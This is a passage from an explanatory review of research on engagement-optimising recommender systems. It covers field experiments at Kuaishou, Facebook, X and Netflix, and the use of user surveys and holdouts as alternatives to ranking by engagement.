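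*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, that tries to maximise the long-term value of the relationship between a viewer and a creator. In a test on a fifth of the users of Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, watch time rose by 0.131% and weekly retention by 0.021%. The company considers that gain in retention significant at its scale. The figures would be the same whether viewers had found creators who suited their existing tastes or had gradually become easier to retain.

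Pinterest, where people collect images, optimizes for long-term engagement indirectly. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain that reinforcement learning remains difficult to deploy, partly because it needs so much data. They looked instead for behaviour within a single day that predicts whether an occasional user will become a regular one over the following two weeks. Saving images and exploring chains of related ones were good predictors, while skimming many topics was not. Pinterest now rewards its ranking models for the predictive behaviour on its home feed, in search and in notifications.

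The ranking model doesn't have to plan weeks ahead in this arrangement, because engineers have already chosen targets that predict future outcomes. In Krueger and colleagues' unit tests, programs looked only at the current round, but an outer process that kept the best performers still selected for long-term influence. A short horizon inside the model therefore isn't enough to rule out such selection. Engineers also act as an outer process when they keep whichever version wins a retention test. Whether they select for influence on users in the same way is untested, and they make far fewer selections than population-based training does.

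### Which changes people would welcome

Even if a company could measure exactly how its recommender changes people, it would still have to decide which changes were bad. A feed can shift people's preferences by turning a casual listener into an opera lover or a casual gambler into a compulsive one.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that training a recommender by reinforcement learning implicitly chooses which of a person's changing preferences should count. A system that adds up clicks over time makes this choice by counting each click according to what the user wants at that moment. If a user becomes a gambler, the system counts their gambling clicks in full and ignores any objection they would have had beforehand.

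Safe shifts give some weight to users' earlier preferences, but they can penalise good changes too. A news service, for example, should change some of its readers' views. Random recommendations are also an odd model of how tastes develop naturally, since nobody forms them by sampling a catalogue at random. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete and will penalise some harmless systems.

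Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that no such baseline can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because the distinction depends on users' preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. Someone may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them. He would be grateful to a recommender that changed his taste, while one that tried to preserve his existing tastes would keep him disliking mushrooms against his wishes.

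The objection also applies to causal diagrams. A diagram can show that a recommendation changes a user's interests, but not whether the user wanted the change. People may also care how a change comes about. They may accept a new taste acquired through deliberate study but resent the same taste if a company used a feed to produce it in order to sell advertising.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could describe the likely effect of its recommendations and ask for consent, somewhat as film classifications warn viewers. It could also show people what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. To give such a warning, the system would have to predict its effect on each person, which Carroll and colleagues managed only roughly and only for simulated users. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might learn to change people's meta-preferences, and so get their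 consent to changes they would once have refused.

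## Randomised experiments with real users

Experiments on live platforms test real people, whereas simulated users have only the weaknesses that researchers give them. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly chose which users would receive the clips, and Luo and colleagues found that late-night use was 14.75% higher among those users than among users it had not chosen.

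### A bedtime reminder that kept people watching

The platform has over 400 million daily users and, like X, ranks items by a score that weights each user's predicted responses. For a random 10% of its users it added a constant, b, to the score of the reminder clips:

Score = usual score + b, between 1 and 5 a.m., until the user has received one reminder

The bonus made a clip more likely to reach the feed without guaranteeing it. The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from the chosen group and 100,000 from the rest, and followed them for eight more weeks.

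During the campaign, total time in the app was 2.18% higher in the chosen group. That is a little over two minutes a day on a platform where people typically spend 1.8 hours. The table gives the effects by week. Its first row differs slightly from the figures above because it comes from weekly instead of daily data.

| Week | Total time in the app | Time between 1 and 5 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +2.07% | +13.82% |
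| 1 week later | +0.86% | +6.93% |
| 4 weeks later | +0.94% | +4.95% |
| 8 weeks later | no detectable effect | +3.60% |

The rise at night was about 15 times its standard error in the campaign week, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Viewing of live broadcasts, which the ranking change did not apply to, stayed the same. Viewing also stayed the same among people who never opened the app at night.

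These averages include many people who received no reminder. About 18.5% of the chosen group received one, compared with 2.3% of the others, so the bonus led to reminders for an extra 16.2% of users. If the bonus changed only those users' behaviour, its effect on them must be about six times the average. On that assumption, Luo and colleagues estimate that a reminder raised a recipient's night use by 93%.

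That percentage compares the recipients' extra viewing with average night use across all users, about a third of whom never opened the app at night. Measured against the average for the other two-thirds, the same increase is about 61%, and it would be smaller still if the recipients were heavier night users than most. Even so, this is a surprisingly large response to one clip of under 30 seconds, and Luo and colleagues also call the effects unusually large for so small a change to the feed.

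The reminder may have worked as intended on some people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before the campaign, night use was about 2% lower in the chosen group, though this difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the recommender learned from the reminders

In Luo and colleagues' explanation, a recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrities seldom shows them any, so it collects little evidence that could correct the estimate. The campaign showed a celebrity to people who would not otherwise have seen one. The system learned from their responses and kept recommending related videos after the bonus had ended.

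The chosen group's feeds changed over the following eight weeks. Games took up 3.9% more of its recommendations than of the other group's, anime 2.5% more and celebrity entertainment 0.6% more, while books took up 2.4% less and cars 1.8% less. The categories that gained most tended to be those the system already recommended to celebrity fans. People also watched a larger share of what the system offered them in almost every category. Luo and colleagues argue that neither passing novelty nor advertising for celebrities would produce this pattern.

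These relative changes are tiny in absolute terms. Games went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Some of the shift could also be a result of the extra night viewing instead of its cause, if people watch more games and less news late at night. A further test checked whether the changes were largest among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most to learn about them. The estimates fit that pattern, but the differences between groups were too small to rule out chance. The evidence that the campaign raised late-night use is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why it did.

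### Whether matching improved

Luo and colleagues interpret the result as better matching, meaning that the feed moved closer to what people wanted. In their mathematical model, viewing depends only on how close the feed is to the user's true taste:

Viewing = h(1 − (true taste − content shown)²), where h always increases

Suppose a user's true taste for celebrity videos is 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the system acts as though it were 0.5. If h leaves its input unchanged, viewing is 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. If the system then acts as though the taste were 0.85, viewing rises to about 0.998. This model assumes that more viewing always means a better match, so a rise in viewing cannot count as independent evidence that the match improved. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, viewing could also rise because the new videos were harder to stop watching.

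People watched a larger share of the recommendations, and the increase lasted for weeks. Both findings support the matching interpretation, and people probably did enjoy many of the extra videos. But someone can enjoy every video between 1 and 3 a.m. and wish the next morning that they had gone to sleep. The ranking formula counted each extra hour at night as a success, although it was a failure by the standard of the campaign, which the platform had presented as a way to reduce unhealthy late-night use.

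A measure meant to protect users had in effect ended up serving the engagement objective. The platform changed the rank of a few clips but not what the system was optimising, so responses to a message about sleep became ordinary training data about what holds attention. The platform could have left those responses out of the training data, or given viewing after 1 a.m. less weight in the score. Luo and colleagues suggest that companies could deliberately use similar campaigns to discover tastes their systems have missed, but acknowledge that this conflicts with the campaign's original purpose.

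Luo and colleagues had data on app use, feed content and demographics, but not on sleep, tiredness, mood or regret, and they leave the effect on welfare as an open question. The extra viewing may have replaced sleep that people needed, or something else they would have watched in bed.

### Turning off autoplay

A much smaller experiment, *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay*, randomly assigned 38 regular Netflix viewers in the United States to switch off autoplay, a feature that keeps people watching, and another 38 to leave it on, for 10 to 17 days in the summer of 2023. The researchers compared each group's viewing with its viewing over the previous six months.

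Both groups watched more than their usual 50 minutes or so a day, perhaps because joining a study about Netflix reminded them of it. The 21-minute difference in daily viewing means that the group without autoplay increased its viewing by less. The effect on single sessions is easier to interpret. Sessions averaged 56 minutes before the study, stayed about the same length with autoplay and became 17.6 minutes shorter without it, relative to the other group. Without autoplay, the pause between episodes grew by 24 seconds, and the time between sessions did not detectably change. A brief pause seems to have been enough for some people to stop watching.

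The researchers used how much each group's earlier viewing had varied to judge whether such differences could be due to chance. This leaves out variation in how people react to being studied, which matters with only 38 people in a group, so the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the differences.

The participants' opinions don't clearly favour having autoplay on or off. Before the study, 95% felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. All of them had autoplay on, but 62% disagreed that they liked content to play automatically. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched it off planned to switch it back on, mostly for convenience, and about a third planned to leave it off. One participant had started counting episodes because each one now required reaching for the remote. The researchers describe autoplay as a manipulative design with potentially damaging effects,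 but they measured viewing and did not test whether people felt or slept better for watching less.

### Paying people to quit

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues, 2020) measured well-being directly by paying people to leave Facebook. The economists recruited American users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The typical answer was about $100. The economists then randomly chose some of the roughly 1,700 people who would accept $102 and paid them to deactivate.

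Quitting Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family or watching television alone. Their self-reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. After the payments ended, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the control group and asked for less money to give it up again.

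The two results are hard to reconcile if people's choices reveal what is good for them. Users put a high price on access to Facebook, but going without it made them slightly happier on average. Some may have underestimated how pleasant a month without Facebook would be. Others may value it for reasons a happiness survey doesn't capture, such as keeping up with the news or hearing from relatives. Participants also knew whether they had quit, which may have influenced their answers.

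In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song studied about 2,000 Americans with Android phones. They offered one randomly chosen group money to use social media and similar apps less for three weeks. The group's use fell by 39% during those weeks and stayed below the control group's after the payments ended, which is consistent with the apps being habit-forming. The researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for limiting their own future screen time, without paying them to use it. This group reduced their use by 16%, which suggests that many wanted to use the apps less. The researchers combined these results with a model of habit and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

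That figure depends on the model, but the voluntary limits are good evidence of self-control problems by themselves, because people without such problems would have little reason to set them. Neither study isolates the effect of the recommender. Someone who quits Facebook also loses messages, groups and birthday reminders, and a phone limit applies to the whole app.

### Removing hostile posts from X

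Researchers can isolate the effect of ranking by changing only the order of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X without the company's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025). Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that reordered the feed before it appeared on the screen.

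A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. About one post in ten had at least four of these features and was counted as hostile. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it either moved hostile posts far down the feed or added extra ones. Each version had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

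The table gives the effects compared with the control groups, all on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger while scrolling | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while scrolling | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects in opposite directions are strong evidence that the posts caused the feelings. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the changes were small, and the effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey. Anger at a political post is also not always harmful, since it may be justified.

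In the 2024 version of the paper, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. ScienceBlog, describing the version in *Science*, reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, but responded at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. By that account, an A/B test judged by time spent would have kept the hostile posts, while one judged by response rate would have demoted them.

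Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but Piccardi and colleagues found that hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Hostility itself may therefore not be what attracts engagement. A ranking that promotes political posts in general could still increase exposure to hostility, without favouring hostile posts over moderate ones.

### Six months with a different feed

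*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique for longer and on more platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension altered what people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers. The researchers had randomly assigned the 9,386 people in their analysis to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of the alternatives ranked posts higher if they showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third added news from 95 credible sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that members of both parties would probably value and the other with posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

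Across the five alternatives, an index of hostility between the parties fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points out of 100. Stray and colleagues equate this with reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation in the United States, which makes a small change sound larger. The hostility index was one of ten main outcomes. If ten independent outcomes are all unaffected, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by luck. The similar finding on X makes luck a less likely explanation.

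Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. The rise suggests that X's existing ranking was not maximising time perfectly, and it is evidence that a less hostile feed does not have to reduce engagement.

Yet people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their well-being did not detectably change. Experiences worsened most with the added news and the posts that contradicted stereotypes. In their blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organisers suggest that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and note that they had not refined the feeds through user testing. Reducing polarisation may be good for a country, but it is another proxy if the aim is to make users better off.

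### When changing the feed changed nothing

Academics and Meta ran the best-known feed experiments during the 2020 American election. According to Stray and colleagues, one experiment replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Others removed reshared posts or political advertisements, or reduced posts from politically like-minded sources. None had a detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

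These results count against the idea that Facebook's ranking was a large and immediate cause of political hostility. The chronological feed was a drastic change, and people who received it spent much less time on the platforms, but their politics stayed the same over three months.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team thinks the 2020 experiments found nothing because they changed the wrong things. A chronological feed still contains any hostile posts a person's contacts write, whereas the later experiments selected posts for their tone or content. That explanation fits the results, but the later experiments found such small effects that the two sets of findings differ little. Attitude surveys also could not have detected lost sleep or time that users regretted spending.

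### Gains from personalised shopping

Some of the best evidence that personalisation helps people comes from online shopping. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly and co-authors, uses a large experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers products in a personalised order and others a uniform order based on bestsellers. Customers who saw the personalised order searched more and bought more.

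The researchers then estimated a model of how people search. They used the model to calculate consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to buyers and what it costs them, and to work out what the retailer's algorithm was optimising. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but customers were still substantially better off than with the bestseller list.

An invented example shows how both can be true. On the bestseller list, a shopper finds a chair that is worth £120 to her and costs £100, a gain of £20. The best chair for her is worth £160 and costs £120, a gain of £40. The retailer instead gives first place to a chair with a higher profit margin, which is worth £150 to her and costs £115. She gains £35, which is £5 less than she would gain from the best chair but £15 more than from the bestseller.

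The finding matters because the algorithm served people well while partly pursuing the company's own interests. Donnelly and co-authors suggest that retailers have a reason to do this, since satisfied customers come back. But the surplus is calculated from people's choices. That method is more convincing for a chair, which people pay for and have time to reconsider, than for the next video in a feed, which is free to start and plays automatically.

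### What random assignment cannot detect

Ordinary usage data can link heavy social media use to unhappiness but can't establish which caused the other, since loneliness may lead people to use social media more. Randomly assigning people to different feeds removes that doubt, but only for the outcomes researchers measure, the people they include and the period they cover.

Even a large experiment can fail to detect rare harm. Suppose 10 people in 100,000 suffer a serious event each year, and a new feed doubles that rate. Over nine weeks, with 100,000 people in each group, there would be about 1.7 cases with the old feed and 3.5 with the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce. For the expected difference to exceed two standard errors, each group would need about 700,000 people. If the feed raised the rate by only 10%, each group would need about 48 million.

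Large platforms have enough users for these experiments. The Chinese company's bonus applied to a tenth of its registered users, which must be more than 40 million people. Measuring hospital visits is harder, because company logs don't record them. A company would have to link its logs to health data, which raises privacy problems.

Surveys of well-being can also miss harm to a small group. If a feed lowered the well-being of 2% of its users by half a standard deviation and did not affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations, about a third of the change in polarisation that Stray and colleagues detected. A finding of no average effect on well-being therefore does not rule out considerable harm to a few people, or harm to some and benefit to others.

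Detecting slow harm requires longer experiments. The autoplay study lasted less than three weeks, and the test on X lasted ten days. Six months is long for such an experiment but short compared with the years over which someone might lose friends or fall behind at school. Participants also drop out. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension for the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, 3,739 answered the last survey. Those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed on the characteristics researchers measured, but they may have differed in other ways.

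Comparing two groups on one platform also misses effects that both groups share. Suppose ranking by engagement has led creators to make angrier videos, which raises everyone's anger by 5 points, and seeing the ranked feed instead of a chronological one adds 1 more. An experiment that switches a few people to the chronological feed would find an effect of 1 point, although ranking is responsible for 6. Similarly, quitting Facebook alone is different from quitting together with all one's friends.

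A shared recommender can also blur the comparison between groups. The Chinese platform trains its recommender on data from all its users, so responses to the sleep reminders may have slightly changed the control group's feeds too. Luo and colleagues conclude that their estimates are probably too low. Stray and colleagues also expect larger effects if a platform adopted their feeds for everyone, since less polarised users share less polarising material and creators would adapt. They could not test this, and creators may adapt to a new ranking by finding new tricks, as Immorlica and colleagues' model of clickbait suggests.

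Finally, companies decide which experiments the public learns about. In CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), Tucker and Allen note that testing a platform's features in the real world generally requires the platform's cooperation, which is rarely given. Browser extensions need no permission, but those used so far could not alter feeds in mobile apps, where most people use social media. Luo and colleagues had a company's cooperation, but the platform remains unnamed and never told them the size of b. Companies constantly run such tests themselves and can withhold unwelcome results, as Meta did with internal research that later emerged in court.

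## User surveys as evidence of harm and as a replacement objective

A feed's logs record what people did with each post, but not whether they were glad to have seen it. Researchers have surveyed users to check whether ranking by engagement gives them what they want. Several platforms now also survey users and use the answers to rank posts.

### Asking Twitter users about each tweet

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted "to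 be shown tweets like" each one when they used Twitter.

The table compares the engagement-ranked tweets with the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement-ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones. The difference for political tweets is small, at most 0.18 points on a scale where yes is 1, indifference is 0 and no is −1. A 0.18-point difference is equivalent to 9 in 100 answers changing from yes to no.

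The engagement-ranked political tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, and they left readers feeling 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranking to make readers happier and less angry, reasoning that happy users come back. Readers felt slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

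People's behaviour favoured the engagement ranking much more clearly than their survey answers did. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day. An A/B test that measured only use would have missed the dissatisfaction with political tweets.

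The survey has weaknesses. Its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Only the engagement-ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so some of the difference between the feeds may reflect who wrote the tweets. People may also give the answer they think is respectable, and someone who says in a survey that they don't want angry political tweets might miss them if they disappeared.

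### Replies to posts that people disagree with

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked people about their values instead of about individual posts. They recruited 715 American X users in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label which of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, each post expressed. They then worked out which values made a post from a followed account more likely to reach the "For You" feed.

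For each user, the researchers ranked the 19 values by their importance to the user and by how much the algorithm promoted them, then compared the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relation. Posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their values, at 0.30, but the algorithm's promotion of those posts had a slight negative correlation with their values, at −0.15.

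The next table shows the correlations by party, including those for the posts that participants responded to in the following 24 hours.

| Compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The posts people liked and reposted mostly matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats were slightly more likely to reply to posts that conflicted with their values. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts to argue with them, and that the algorithm counts those replies as interest and shows people more posts to argue with.

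Replies could have this effect even though they made up only 6.8% of responses, because X gives them much more weight than likes. The researchers cite documentation from 2023 in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would account for about two-thirds of the total score if all the other responses were likes. In the weights reported in August 2026, a reply counted ten times as much as a like, which would reduce the share to about 42%.

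There is much less evidence for this loop than for the mismatch. The personal data contain 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, of which only about 65 would be replies. The researchers write that the mechanism still needs a causal test. A second, preregistered study again found a negative correlation between promotion and values for Democrats (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

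Stanford HAI's news article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. This overstates the researchers' finding, which does not hold for likes or reposts. Content that conflicts with someone's values also does not necessarily harm them, because some people want to see opposing views so they can respond.

### Zuckerberg on content near the limit

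A company can compare behaviour with survey answers on a far larger scale. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, wrote in his November 2018 note *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* that users respond to a post more, on average, the closer it comes to the limit of what the platform allows, even when "they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". He added that this pattern held wherever Facebook set the limit and for almost every category of content.

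Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) quote the passage in *Better Feeds* and reject Zuckerberg's description of the pattern as "natural". They argue that creators make posts to suit the ranking, so a company that rewards engagement helps to produce the borderline posts that attract engagement.

The quoted passage contains no figures, but other Facebook research suggests the same thing. The company asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world. According to a 2020 internal analysis cited by Cunningham and colleagues, "good" answers were less common than average and "bad" answers more common for posts with very high reach, especially the top 1% to 2%.

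YouTube's engineer, by contrast, writes that the company has no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and that videos claiming the Earth is flat get far fewer views than videos claiming it is round. But YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, which reduces their views. The two companies may also be measuring different things. Few people may watch flat-Earth videos, but those who come across one may still be unusually likely to respond.

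### From star ratings to "valued watchtime"

If people engage with things they dislike, a platform could rank by what they say they like. YouTube's "valued watchtime" is an attempt to do so for viewing time, and it works in stages:

1. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars. It asks those who give a low or a high rating for their reasons, such as whether the video was inspirational or meaningful.
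2. It counts the time spent on a video as valued only if the viewer gives four or five stars.
3. Most viewers never answer, so it trains a model on the ratings it has and uses the model to predict what everybody else would have answered.
4. It keeps some real ratings out of the training data and checks the predictions against them.
5. It uses the predictions to rank videos, alongside clicks, watch time, shares, likes and dislikes.

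YouTube has not published the formula that combines these signals. A simple version would be:

Expected valued watchtime = P(four or five stars) × expected minutes

Here is how it could change a ranking, with invented numbers.

| Video | Expected minutes | P(four or five stars) | Expected valued watchtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity gossip | 12 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Language lesson | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 |

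Ranking by valued watchtime instead of watch time alone puts the lesson first in place of the gossip. The formula would help the engineer who stayed up late watching random videos if he would have rated them low.

TikTok uses surveys mainly to find out what people don't want. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe two questionnaires that appear in the feed. One asks whether the user liked a recent video, and the other asks whether a video is suitable for TikTok and, if not, why. A neural network predicts each answer, and the ranking adds the predictions to its usual score:

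Final score = w₁ × P(answer₁) + … + wₙ × P(answerₙ) + score from likes, follows and other behaviour

This is the same kind of weighted sum that X uses, with predicted answers added to predicted actions. After TikTok introduced the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes fell by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

Survey answers are scarce. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou that asks viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video. The question appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of the people who see it click on it, so the system gets less than one answer for every 10,000 views. The engineers had to give the answers their own part of the neural network, because the much larger amount of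 click and watch-time data would otherwise have outweighed them.

To check whether the answers were valid, Li and colleagues compared them with behaviour. People who chose "satisfied" also responded to the video more than they usually did, and people who chose "dissatisfied" responded less. This suggests that people don't answer the survey at random. But a survey is most useful where it disagrees with behaviour, and agreement on average doesn't show which is right in those cases.

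### Correcting for who answers

People who answer surveys differ from people who don't. TikTok's engineers correct for this by first predicting how likely each user is to answer, then giving each answer a weight:

Weight of an answer = 1 ÷ P(this user answers when asked)

Suppose TikTok shows a survey to 2,000 people. Half are keen on surveys, and 4% of them answer. The other half are reluctant, and 1% of them answer.

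| Group | Asked | Answers | "I don't like it" | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keen | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 25 |
| Reluctant | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | 100 |

Seven of the 50 answers are negative, or 14%. With weights, they count for 4 × 25 + 3 × 100 = 400 out of 2,000, or 20%. The weighted figure is right if the ten reluctant people who answered resemble the 990 who didn't.

The assumption that users who skip a survey are as satisfied as those who answer it is hard to check. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings*, a 2018 study of a customer chat service, used the text of the chats to predict how customers who left no rating would have rated the service. The model predicted that most of them were dissatisfied, unlike the customers who left ratings. These predictions may be wrong, since the model learned from customers who did respond, but they are a reason to doubt the assumption.

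### What long-term holdouts have found

Ranking on signals other than engagement can reduce engagement at first. To see whether the drop lasts, some platforms keep a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, on an older or different version for months or years.

Cunningham and colleagues collected results of this kind after a workshop in which 18 people from seven large platforms and several research institutions compared what they knew. Facebook, for example, had removed several quality measures, including penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, so a short A/B test would have supported dropping the penalties. After two years, however, they were less active than everyone else.

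YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos followed a similar course. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above the holdout group's. The engineer's own account mentions only the later rise.

These tests concerned quality scores, which a company assigns to an item regardless of who is watching. The evidence on surveys is less public. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used predicted survey answers. Several reported that at least one of their prediction models was associated with people staying longer, though other models were not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this.

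Published results for other outcomes are mixed. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether users would call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Northwestern University (2026) describes a test in which researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that ranked very frequent posters and toxic posts lower. They analysed about 20 million posts over two months and surveyed participants every week. The altered feed reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

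Long-term activity still measures use, so it cannot detect harm that keeps people watching. One holdout experiment did ask people directly about their welfare. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a ranking change meant to favour "meaningful social interaction" and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and a six-month holdout group. Even a survey of that size could miss serious harm to a small share of users, because it could reliably detect only average differences above about 0.013 standard deviations, assuming the two groups were equal in size.

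Several platforms told the workshop that they often see large differences between countries, age groups, and heavy and light users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be harmless to most people but not to someone with an eating disorder. They cite work on a YouTube recommender that aimed to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who saw the most of it, rather than for the average user.

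Moehring and colleagues want to require platforms to continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the results and submit them to independent audits. For countries outside the United States, they also propose that platforms measure and disclose the total harm to groups at particular risk.

### People who never answer

The fewer people answer a survey, the more its result depends on what the rest would have answered. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) defines nonresponse bias as the average for the whole population minus the average for those who responded. If r is the share who respond, this works out as:

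Nonresponse bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who didn't respond − average of those who did)

The survey in that paper had a response rate of about 0.6%. Suppose the people who answered gave an average of 4.5 stars, and the others would have given 3.5. The survey would then overstate average satisfaction by 0.994 × (4.5 − 3.5), or almost a full star. Collecting ten times as many answers at the same response rate would not reduce this bias.

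TikTok's weights reduce this bias only if every kind of user sometimes answers. If a group's chance of answering is zero, the formula divides by zero, and there are no answers to weight. This applies to people who have collapsed or left the platform. Kuaishou's survey question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so it also misses viewers who find a video so upsetting that they leave before then.

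Valued watchtime could even reward a video for incapacitating people. In the earlier example, the harmless clip A averaged 4 minutes and clip B averaged 4.71, because B kept playing for an hour in front of the 3% of viewers who collapsed. Suppose that 90% of the people who rate either clip give it four or five stars. The people who collapsed don't rate it, so the model learns only from the other viewers and predicts a 90% chance of a high rating for everyone.

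Clip A: 0.9 × 4.00 = 3.60

Clip B: 0.9 × 4.71 = 4.24

Clip B still ranks first. If the system ranks separately for each user, it predicts 0.9 × 60 = 54 valued minutes for each person at risk, because the survey-based prediction counts the hour that person spends unconscious as satisfying.

YouTube's check against withheld ratings would not reveal the mistake, because those ratings also come from people who were able to answer.

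### When a predicted rating becomes the target

A predicted rating is also a proxy metric, even for users who are able to answer. One platform at the workshop reported a correlation of about 0.2 between its predictions and people's real answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation in those answers. Ranking by such predictions can still help. If the relationship is linear, a video whose predicted rating is two standard deviations above average can be expected to get a real rating 0.4 standard deviations above average. But most of its apparent advantage is error, and a system that picks the highest predictions from thousands of videos will tend to pick those it overestimates.

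Even with better predictions, designers would still have to decide what to ask. Workshop participants often found large differences between the answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?". People also tend to give fours and fives on a five-point scale. One YouTube survey offered mostly positive options, up to "absolutely outstanding", apparently to separate good videos from excellent ones.

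Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings of its survey questions until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify a controversial change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company adopted the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Ratings of individual videos may also miss problems with a whole evening of watching. Kuaishou deliberately asks about the immediate experience, so a viewer could be satisfied with each of 80 videos and still regret staying up to watch them. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished the posts that draw engagement from the posts an ideal feed would put first. They judged feeds as a whole by the balance and diversity of views, which a rating of a single post can't capture.

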